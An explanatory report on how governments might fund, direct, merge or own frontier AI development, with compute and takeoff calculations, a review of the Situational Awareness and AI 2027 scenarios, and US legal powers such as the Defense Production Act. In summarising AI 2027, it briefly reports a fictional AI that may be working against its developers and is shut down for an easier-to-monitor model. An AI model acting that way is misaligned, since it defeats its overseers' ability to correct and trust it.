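# State mobilization for AI: how large national projects could be and how they would change the speed of AI takeoff

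## What state mobilization for AI means and how its effects are measured

State mobilization for AI means that a government funds, directs, merges or owns the development of the most capable AI at the scale of wars and national megaprojects. Today, a handful of private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, and decide for themselves how much to spend and what to build. The possibility of a state taking over some of those decisions used to interest mainly AI safety researchers, officials in classified discussions and scenario writers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* dates the start of public attention to early 2026, when the US Department of War and Anthropic clashed over the military use of AI.

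State mobilization for AI is usually compared to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) its top recommendation. The US Department of Energy has since made the same comparison several times, as Berg and Ho (2025) note in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development.

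### Four degrees of state involvement

A government can involve itself in an industry to four degrees.

- **Funding.** The government pays and leaves the work to the recipient. A research grant to a university laboratory works this way.
- **Directing.** The company stays private, but the government decides what it makes first or for whom. In the United States the main tool is the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets the president put government orders at the front of the queue. The government invoked it more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic, by Berg and Ho's count, in part to redirect medical supplies, the example that the blogger jhallard gives in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*
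- **Merging.** The government makes rivals combine. Britain's Railways Act of 1921 grouped more than a hundred railway companies into four, and shareholders went on owning them.
- **Owning.** The government takes the property itself. Britain did this to the same railways in 1948.

The degrees can overlap. In the Manhattan Project, the government owned the plutonium works at Hanford, while the chemical company DuPont built and ran them. The word "nationalization" can obscure such differences as much as it clarifies them, according to the Cairo Review's article. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes nationalization in every form, distinguishes "hard" nationalization, or outright ownership, from "soft" nationalization, which includes equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships. By that definition, a government that holds a minority stake in a company has softly nationalized it,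 even if the government has no say in which model the company trains next.

Each degree also exists at a scale too small to be called mobilization. Berg and Ho define an "AI Manhattan Project" as one that the US government starts and that consolidates private AI resources, above all compute, the computing power that companies use to train, run and experiment with AI models. Total investment in compute must also reach a share of gross domestic product (GDP) like that of the Manhattan Project at its peak, about 0.4 percent, or of NASA at the height of the Apollo programme, about 0.8 percent. They leave open how secret the project would be and how far it would rely on private firms, and they neither recommend nor predict it.

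Spending now does little to distinguish a state project, since private AI investment worldwide was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. The other two features, state initiative and the pooling of private compute and staff under one direction, would set a national project apart.

### Compute and how to count it

A developer with more computing power, or compute, can train a larger AI model on more data. A modern model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. During training, the model processes very large datasets, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, so the compute needed grows with the size of the model and the dataset. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, attributes most AI progress to this kind of scaling and reports that the compute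 used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Recent gains in AI capability have come increasingly from further training after the initial stage and from giving a model more compute while it works on an answer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Research also uses compute. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the hardware supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would devote 35 percent of its compute to experiments and another 20 percent to generating artificial training data. A government that gives a company more chips therefore speeds up several activities at once.

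The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes compute as both a stock, measured in FLOP, and a flow, measured in FLOP per second, much as water can be measured in litres or litres per second. A training run, the single long computation that produces a model, is measured in FLOP. Its size is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the fraction of that speed the developer achieves in practice, times the duration. The H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A hundred thousand of them, working for 100 days at 40 percent of their peak speed, perform about 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP. The largest run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2×10²⁵.

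Developers can increase the compute used in a training run by running it for longer, and the duration of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make no economic sense, a limit the industry would reach around 2027 on current trends. After that, larger runs would require more or better chips.

Because companies use many kinds of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Dean uses a slightly different measure, total processing performance. Both measures work better for training than for running finished models, where memory speed matters more, and Dean uses memory speed to estimate how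 many AI researchers a company could run.

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which calls its company figures tentative. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a government that merged the two would acquire mainly rental contracts and very few data centers.

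### Takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI that automates a modest share of human work to AI that exceeds people at nearly all of it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. Researchers choose different start and end points. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* starts at human-level AI, about where Davidson stops, and ends with AI far beyond it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses other milestones, including the full automation of coding and AI much better than the best humans at virtually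 all cognitive tasks. Estimates of takeoff speed depend heavily on these choices. Davidson's best guess is about three years for his own interval and less than one year for Bostrom's.

Davidson's method treats takeoff as a distance to cover at some speed. The distance is measured in "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software, so better algorithms count as extra chips. Davidson guesses that the final milestone needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, or four factors of ten. In the simplest version of the calculation, which leaves out AI's own contribution to research, effective compute grows by half a factor of ten each year, so takeoff lasts eight years. A government could shorten that by raising the speed or by covering part of the distance in one jump.

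### From political decision to faster progress

State mobilization leads to better AI models through five steps: leaders decide to act, their decision releases money, the money buys hardware, someone pools the hardware for one project, and the project turns it into AI progress. A failure at any step limits all the later ones.

Public money has no effect where it replaces private spending that would have happened anyway. Economists call the part that raises total spending additionality. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the hardware supply chain expands only as fast as its slowest link. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. Three companies make the fast memory inside them, which was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines that the chip factories depend on. If any of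 these companies cannot expand, extra money mostly raises prices. Data centres also cause delays, since one that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build.

Pooling offers a large gain because compute is so dispersed. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Time is the obstacle at the last step, because developers precede a very large run with smaller ones that expose problems, and these have to happen in sequence. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and far more human effort than the company expected. Their estimate takes the first two steps for granted by assuming political support and ample money, and mainly examines the physical limits.

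A hypothetical example shows how the losses combine. Suppose a government puts $200 billion a year into an industry that already spends $400 billion a year, and half of the public money displaces private spending. Total spending rises to $500 billion, 1.25 times what it was. If the extra demand raises hardware prices by 10 percent, the industry buys about 1.14 times as much hardware as before.

### Years saved by a jump in compute

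A factor of 1.14, or of 10, means little until one knows how fast compute was growing already. A single formula converts the factor into time. Suppose the leading company has an amount of compute C and multiplies it by g every year, so that after t years it has C × gᵗ. Now a government pools several companies and buys more chips, and the project has M × C at once. Without the government, the company would have reached that amount after T years, where

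gᵀ = M.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives T × ln g = ln M, and therefore

**T = ln M / ln g.**

Like Davidson's calculation, this divides a distance by a speed. The distance here is the size of the jump, and the speed is the existing growth rate. For a tenfold jump (M = 10) when compute already quadruples every year (g = 4), T is ln 10 / ln 4 = 2.30 / 1.39, or about 1.7 years. Berg and Ho expect that consolidation alone would give a project four to five times the compute of the largest existing one and move scaling forward by about a year. The formula agrees, giving 1.0 to 1.2 years for a jump of that size.

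| Jump in compute (M) | Years saved if g = 2.5 | Years saved if g = 4 | Years saved if g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

In the invented example, even if the leading project's whole stock of compute grew by the factor of 1.14, the project would gain only about five weeks at g = 4. Pooling rivals' compute to reach four times the leader's stock would gain it a year.

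The right value of g depends on what one counts. Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 6 for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020, and about 4 for OpenAI's total compute in 2024 and 2025. Dean projected 3.4 for the leading company through 2027. The computing power of all new AI chips sold grows more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, but compute may grow at a different rate from spending because a dollar buys more computation each year.

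A jump in compute saves less time when private companies' compute is growing faster. Epoch AI expects that the leading developers could absorb much of the world's remaining compute within a few years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production. At g = 2.5, a tenfold jump would save 2.5 years. But such a jump would by then be much harder to arrange, because the leaders would already hold most of the chips that a merger could pool.

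The formula counts years of compute growth, but AI progress also depends on software. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that better algorithms make each unit of training compute about 3.5 times as productive every year. If algorithms kept improving at that rate regardless of hardware, effective compute would grow 14-fold a year at g = 4, and a tenfold jump in chips would save only about 0.9 years. But finding better algorithms requires experiments, which require compute. In the paper's model, experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic research. Its equations imply that a tenfold jump in both chips and experimental compute would save 0.9 years at first, and that the saving would approach the full 1.7 years as the research catches up.

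The effect on takeoff also depends on when the jump happens. If growth is otherwise steady, a jump during takeoff shortens it, while a jump before AI reaches Davidson's 20 percent mark makes takeoff start and end earlier by the same amount, without changing its length.

All of this applies to a one-time jump in compute, after which growth returns to its old rate. The jump puts the project a fixed number of years ahead of where it would have been. By contrast, a lasting rise in the growth rate saves more time the longer it continues. For example, if compute grew eightfold a year instead of fourfold, a project would reach 64 times today's level in two years instead of three, and 4,096 times today's level in four years instead of six.

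Whitfill and colleagues estimated the same effect for a slowdown in compute growth. They measured AI progress by time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that an AI completes at a given success rate. Time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, its growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth halves time horizon growth. Under OpenAI's spending forecasts, compute growth slows from about 2028. In the model, this delays AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and AI that completes them 80 percent of the time by seven years. The model assumes no runaway in which AI improves its own software without needing more chips. The evidence for the link between the two growth rates comes from only two families of models, and they describe it as consistent with the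 theory but not decisive.

A merger can happen only once, so it counts as a one-time jump. To raise the growth rate permanently, a government would have to expand chip factories, memory production and power supply every year, faster than private demand was already expanding them.

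## National AI projects in published scenarios

Most predictions of a national AI project appear in scenarios, which describe future events in order, with dates. The two best known are *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a long essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. In both, private companies make fast progress first, and that progress leads the government to get involved.

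### Aschenbrenner's project of 2027 or 2028

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. He later founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), called the essay a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley but warned that Aschenbrenner relies on "lots of speculation and projection".

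He starts with hardware. In the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he projects the size of the largest cluster (a group of linked chips that work as one machine). He begins with the one on which OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 and extends the trend in training compute, so that it grows about tenfold every two years.

| Year | H100-equivalents in the largest cluster | Cost | Power |
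|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

Aschenbrenner's power figures are based on one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, including cooling and networking. The 2030 cluster would use more than a fifth of US electricity production. His cost figures involve more judgement. A cluster 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would cost $5 trillion at 2022 prices. He assumes that computation per dollar improves by about 35 percent a year, which over eight years would reduce the cost to about $450 billion, less than half his figure for 2030. He expects the need for new power plants to raise costs, and he presents all the figures as rough calculations.

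Companies also need chips to serve customers, so total spending is much larger. Aschenbrenner projects that worldwide AI investment will roughly double each year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. By 2028, AI chips would require as much leading-edge production as TSMC's current total. He expects companies to invest ahead of revenue and to keep spending more as long as earlier spending keeps paying off. He thinks a company like Google or Microsoft could have AI revenue of $100 billion a year by about 2026, which would justify investing hundreds of billions.

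In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that the trillion-dollar cluster might take a national consortium, but he thinks AGI will probably need a cluster of only about $100 billion, or less. By his estimates, private companies could afford to reach AGI without the state, so his case for a government project has to rest on something other than funding.

It rests mainly on security. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner argues that no private company can protect its models from the full effort of Chinese espionage, because this would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical defence of data centers. He also argues that:

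- a chief executive should not have sole command of what would be the most powerful military technology in the world;
- competing companies would struggle to slow down together when a safety problem appeared, whereas one project could spend some of its lead on solving it;
- the government would need the technology quickly to defend the country against new weapons and cyberattacks.

Aschenbrenner concedes that governments have poor incentives and that he is not confident a state project would handle a crisis competently, but he considers start-ups a worse option.

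Aschenbrenner compares the political decision to the US response to Covid in spring 2020. In early March the mayor of New York was still dismissing fears of the virus, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. Aschenbrenner expects a similar turn once scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is near. Alarming demonstrations, such as an AI that helps novices make biological weapons, would hasten it, and he considers the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI companies a fairly likely trigger. He predicts a sombre mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027 and a project under way between late 2026 and 2028. The comparison with Covid supports a fast vote in Congress but not a fast build-up, because a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build.

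Aschenbrenner thinks the government could carry out the project without literally nationalizing AI companies. It might deal with them as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with them and the cloud providers. The companies would merge more or less "voluntarily", a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He does not break down this spending or give a figure for the project's share of compute.

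Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", a prediction of what will happen whether or not anyone likes it, but readers have also taken it as advocacy. The New Atlantis, in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, writes that he both expects and calls for a new Manhattan Project, and Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reads the essay as a call for the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. They have good reason to, since Aschenbrenner also calls the project the only sane option. His prediction deserves some caution because he argues for the outcome he forecasts and attaches no probability to it.

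### Two national projects in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe their scenario month by month. A fictional company, OpenBrain, leads the American field, with its rivals three to nine months behind. In mid-2026, a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind, and China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027, China acts first. Its leader, worried about falling behind, begins to nationalize AI research in mid-2026. Companies start sharing ideas, and over the following year the best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent. The collective soon uses almost half of China's AI compute, though much of that compute stays in existing data centers. Over 80 percent of China's new chips go to a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The zone holds about 2 million H100-equivalents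 by February 2027 (40 percent of China's AI compute) and 5 million by August (60 percent). The scenario's short summary puts the zone at 10 percent of world compute, but its detailed figures imply 6 to 8 percent, and 10 percent is a better match for all of China's AI compute.

In August 2027, DeepCent advances at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has about half as much compute. Pooling nearly all of its compute does not make up for the small national total.

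The US government moves more slowly. In late 2026 the Department of Defense begins contracting OpenBrain directly for cyber work, data analysis and research. The AI Futures Project specifies the contract type and a high-priority rating in its notes, but says it is "not at all confident" that this is the most likely arrangement. In February 2027 someone in the cabinet raises nationalization. The President's advisers, all technology industry leaders, persuade him against it, and he only adds security requirements to the contract. Then China steals OpenBrain's best model, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team.

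By August 2027 AIs are doing most of the research at OpenBrain. The White House draws up a plan to take trailing companies' data centers under the Defense Production Act and give them to OpenBrain, in case America's lead comes under threat. In October a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's newest AI may be working against its developers, and the government joins the company's leaders on a new Oversight Committee. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which the committee votes to keep using the AI, and a "slowdown" ending, in which it votes to slow down and reassess.

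The American merger happens in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain at first only restricts the suspect AI, then shuts it down as the evidence against it mounts. The replacement is easier to monitor but much weaker, speeding up research 20-fold compared with 70-fold for its predecessor. DeepCent catches up. To protect the US lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act in November 2027 to "effectively shut down the AGI projects of the top 5 trailing US AI companies". These companies sell most of their compute to OpenBrain for nominal sums, and in return their leaders join the merged project. The merger raises OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent, which makes up for the time it lost to safety. The United States has about 70 percent in total, but the rest is scattered, in critical use or too hard to secure.

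The scenario gives no large cost for any of these state actions, and its spending is overwhelmingly private. Dean's compute forecast puts total AI data-center spending at $400 billion in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Dean labels the sections on chip production and on who uses the chips "uncertain but informed" and says they do not depend much on the story. He calls his breakdown of a company's compute use a best guess.

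The politics is more speculative. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that "much of this is guesswork" and that their uncertainty increases substantially after 2026, when most of the government's actions take place. The scenario shows roughly the course of events they thought most likely, though their median dates for AGI were somewhat later. They wrote the race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next, but for the slowdown ending they worked from a difficult starting point towards a good outcome. The American merger, which happens in the slowdown ending, is therefore less of a forecast than the Chinese one, which happens before the story splits.

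### Scenarios that change the state's role

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes that the US government takes direct control of AGI development and proposes seven safety features for such a project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports serious security weaknesses in frontier AI development, including Chinese-made parts in data centers, and says the country must fix them "whether or not we launch a national project". Neither work is evidence that such a project is likely.

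In a 2026 variation on the AI 2027 story, three American companies are about a month apart, and none has a clear lead. Congress requires them to give the Department of Energy their models for testing and authorizes $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. In October 2027 the two trailing companies merge voluntarily. A month later, after US intelligence learns that a Chinese AI has overtaken the American ones, the President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of the former leader's compute to the merged company, whose AI has looked more trustworthy in government tests. Because the companies are nearly equal, the government has to choose a winner, and it does not have to choose the one that was ahead. The writer keeps the 2027 dates to isolate the effect of the changes, not as a median forecast.

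*Europe 2031* (2026) forecasts that, under current policy, Europe's share of world AI compute will rise from roughly 5 percent to 8 percent in 2028, then fall back to just above 5 percent in 2031. In the epilogue, governments adopt a much more ambitious policy and aim for 15 percent by 2031. That would be some 55 GW of a world total of about 370 GW, compared with 21 GW by default. Even if Europe decided in 2026, most of the extra capacity would come online only in 2030 or 2031. The forecast also assumes that the policy would not raise the world total, since the chip supply chain is already producing close to its maximum. About nine percentage points of Europe's share would come from the United States, and world AI progress would speed up little or not at all.

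In 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, projected 435 GW of AI compute by 2030. *Europe 2031* forecasts slower growth and reports that the group's own forthcoming work does too. Annual growth would fall from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that chip factories depend on. A merger saves more time when growth is slower. For a project whose compute grows only as fast as the world's, doubling the stock saves 0.9 years at 2.2-fold growth and 3.1 years at 1.25-fold growth.

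| Scenario | Trigger | Date | Form | Money | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Situational Awareness | Agreement that AGI is near, alarming demonstrations, Chinese spying | Late 2026 to 2028 | Defence contracts or joint venture; companies merge "voluntarily" | Trillions from Congress | Not given |
| China, Kokotajlo and colleagues | Fear of falling behind | From mid-2026 | Companies merge into one collective; new chips go to one zone | Not given | Almost half of China's at first; about 10 percent of the world's in China by August 2027 |
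| United States, Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | Lead lost after a safety slowdown | November 2027 | Forced sale of rivals' compute; joint committee | Token payments | 20 percent of the world's, rising to 50 |
| United States, 2026 variation | Chinese AI overtakes American AI | November 2027 | Forced sale of former leader's compute to a rival | $1.5 billion for safety research | Most of the former leader's |
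| Europe, *Europe 2031*, epilogue | Change of policy | Decision in 2026, capacity in 2030–31 | Support for data centers, including sovereign ones | Not given | 15 percent of the world's, against about 5 |

### The dated claims and events to the end of 2026

Superintelligence, an AI newsletter, reports that the Department of Defense awarded OpenAI a $200 million prototype contract on 16 June 2025, with work due to finish by July 2026. The award came more than a year before the fictional defence contract in AI 2027 and covered similar tasks, including defence against cyberattacks and analysis of programme data. Zhang, in *OpenAI's $200 Million Pentagon Deal Signals Deepening Silicon Valley Pivot to Defense* (2025), describes it as the company's largest and most direct engagement with the US government up to then. The contract was still small, at less than 2 percent of the $12.5 billion that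 Dean projected the leading company would spend on compute in 2025. The government was buying a product, and OpenAI continued to direct its own research.

The Defense Production Act also came up about 18 months earlier than in the scenario, but for a different purpose. In February 2026, according to the newsletter ExoBrain, the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic unless the company agreed to unrestricted military use of its AI, Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to remove safeguards against mass civilian surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". *OpenAI-DoW Deal*, from the think tank BISI, notes that the government had previously reserved this designation for foreign adversaries such as Huawei.

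Neither Aschenbrenner's scenario nor AI 2027 has a dispute over the terms of military use as the first serious test of state power. Both also assume that company leaders would go along with a merger. AI 2027 does warn that resistance would create "a huge political and legal nightmare", and the Anthropic case makes resistance look more likely than either scenario does.

The forecast of a Chinese project has been less accurate. Chinese AI companies were still competing with one another in late 2026, and they had less compute to pool than the scenario supposed. *Europe 2031* puts China's share at about 5 percent of the world total in H100-equivalents. That is about 1 million of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025, while the scenario implies about 2 million for the same date. China's share of power is higher, at 11.5 percent, because Chinese chips use more electricity for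 the same work. China would have needed twice the compute it had a year earlier to fill the scenario's fictional zone by February 2027.

Dean's worldwide figures were more accurate. He projected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, close to the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates. He estimated that they would need 15 GW of power, whereas *Europe 2031* gives about 30 GW of AI data-center capacity at the start of 2026. Part of that gap may arise because his figure measures power needed and the other measures capacity.

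Private investment grew faster than either scenario assumed. Aschenbrenner expected about $500 billion of AI investment in 2026 and Dean expected $600 billion of data-center spending, while private AI investment was approaching $1 trillion. These totals do not cover exactly the same things, but Stargate, OpenAI's data-center venture, alone had commitments of roughly $100 billion a year, according to The New Atlantis. The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be about the same amount today.

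Aschenbrenner predicted "some form" of government project no later than 2028. The contracts of 2025 and 2026 partly meet that description if a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing counts. A stricter definition would require the government to pool the companies' compute and staff under one direction, which it had not done by late 2026.

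## What could trigger a takeover, and what powers governments hold

By December 2026 the US government had bought AI, threatened an AI company and negotiated with industry leaders, but it had not taken control of any company's compute. To do that, it would need an event that changed officials' minds and a law that let them act.

### Events that could change officials' minds

War has the clearest record as a trigger. In December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, President Wilson took over the country's railways under a 1916 law. The government returned them in 1920.

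Governments still use such powers quickly in wartime. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. In June, President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to clear bottlenecks in munitions production (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). In October, as fuel prices rose, he invoked it again for oil production and refining (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). Both orders covered goods that the war had made scarce or expensive, and neither concerned AI.

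A crisis over Taiwan could make AI chips scarce in the same way, since TSMC fabricates nearly all of the leading ones. Chips already in American data centers would become very hard to replace, and the government would have a strong reason to decide who used them. This is an inference from other shortages, because no war has cut off the supply of advanced chips. A blockade would also limit a national project, which could pool existing compute but would struggle to add more.

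Fear of a rival's lead can push a government to act, as it did in the US during the space race. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and Congress created NASA the following July. President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, six weeks after Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth. Similar fears led the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission to recommend a Manhattan-style programme for AI in 2024. It wanted Congress to fund a race to AGI through multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the Pentagon to give AI its highest priority rating for supplies. Congress had not created the programme by December 2026.

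One reason may be that the United States has not visibly fallen behind. China holds only about 5 percent of the world's AI compute. While the United States leads, competition with China has mostly been an argument for leaving companies alone. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) reports the administration's view that excessive regulation could weaken the country against China.

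Proof that China had stolen American models might change this, and Aschenbrenner lists it among the likely triggers for a takeover. Wiblin thinks it's entirely possible that such theft is already happening (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). But he proposes a law requiring companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models, which would leave the companies in private hands.

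A serious accident or attack can lead either to a government takeover or to stricter rules. About ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed a law replacing private airport screeners with federal employees. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, regulators tightened safety rules, but private utilities kept their reactors.

So far, the government's response to alarming AI research has been milder than either. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs impractical amounts of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough to prompt an emergency review group, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. Three days later, the White House repeated its assessment that such discoveries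 "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This was a weak test of the trigger because the discovery had harmed nobody.

The financial failure of a large developer could also lead to a government takeover. In peacetime the US government has usually come to own large companies by rescuing them. It took about 80 percent of the insurer AIG in 2008 and about 61 percent of General Motors in 2009, and had sold both stakes by the end of 2013. No leading AI developer had needed such a rescue by December 2026. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested a government guarantee for the company's borrowing, then withdrew the suggestion. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that other companies would replace any that failed.

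Rescuing a failed OpenAI or Anthropic would also help a national project less than the General Motors precedent suggests, because General Motors owned its factories, while the AI companies rent most of their compute.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War with seven parts, called titles. Title II, which let the president requisition property, lapsed on 30 June 1953, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mission Critical*. GAO, the audit office of Congress, lists three titles that remain in force. Under these, the government can order, pay and coordinate companies, but it has no general power to seize them.

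Under Title I, the president can require companies to accept contracts for national defence and put them ahead of other work, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* explains. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. In AI, the simplest uses would involve hardware. The government could put its own order for Nvidia chips ahead of Microsoft's, or claim space in a cloud company's data centers for a defence laboratory. Title I also lets the president allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, which is the closest the Act comes to a power to pool compute.

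Ordering a company to change its model would be harder. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order for an item it does not supply. If the Pentagon had ordered a version of Claude without safeguards in February 2026, Anthropic could have argued that it sold no such product. The government could have replied that it wanted the same product on different terms. The Pentagon did not issue the order, so no court settled the question.

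Title III lets the government support production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and promises to purchase, and by installing equipment in private factories. The president must first find that a product is essential to national defence and that domestic industry cannot meet demand in time without help, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Trump made five such findings on energy on 20 April 2026. AI chips would easily pass the first test, but the second is more debatable because private investors are already paying to expand chip production about as fast as the supply chain permits. Power equipment might be a better candidate.

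Title VII's provision on voluntary agreements, which Trump used for munitions, lets rival companies cooperate under government supervision with protection from antitrust law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could use such an agreement to share security methods, safety research and perhaps some compute. This would fit the "voluntary" combination that Aschenbrenner expects, although a full merger would go well beyond cooperation.

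The same title lets the government collect information from industry. President Biden used it in October 2023 to order developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Congress has to keep renewing most of the Defense Production Act. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. The annual defence law then extended the Act to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

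On 3 September Trump signed a stopgap funding law that also extends the government's powers under the Defense Production Act, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The stopgap funding ends on 11 December 2026, as do other extensions in the bill text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), so the Act probably expires then too unless Congress renews it again. A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend it by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

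If the Defense Production Act lapsed, the government could not issue new priority orders, but much of the system would remain in place. Contracts the government had already signed under the Act would stay in force, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the section on voluntary agreements as one of four with no expiry date.

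### Seizure and its limits

Declaring a national emergency gives the president only the particular powers that Congress has written into other laws, not general power over companies. The best known of these laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. He could use it to stop a Chinese company from buying American AI services, but not to take over OpenAI.

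An older law, Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, comes closer. It lets the president place compulsory orders for goods that Congress has authorized for the armed forces, and take over the plant of a producer that refuses. Congress wrote it with physical goods in mind, so a court would have to decide whether an AI model counts as one of the "articles or materials" it covers.

The main limit on presidential seizure comes from the Supreme Court case *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and in June the Court ruled against Truman six to three because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress had given him the power. Some laws, including Section 18, did allow seizure, but Truman had not followed them.

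Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case has since become the standard test of presidential power. The president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Congress let the requisition power lapse a year after the ruling and has not restored it. A president who seized an AI company by executive order alone would therefore have a weak legal case.

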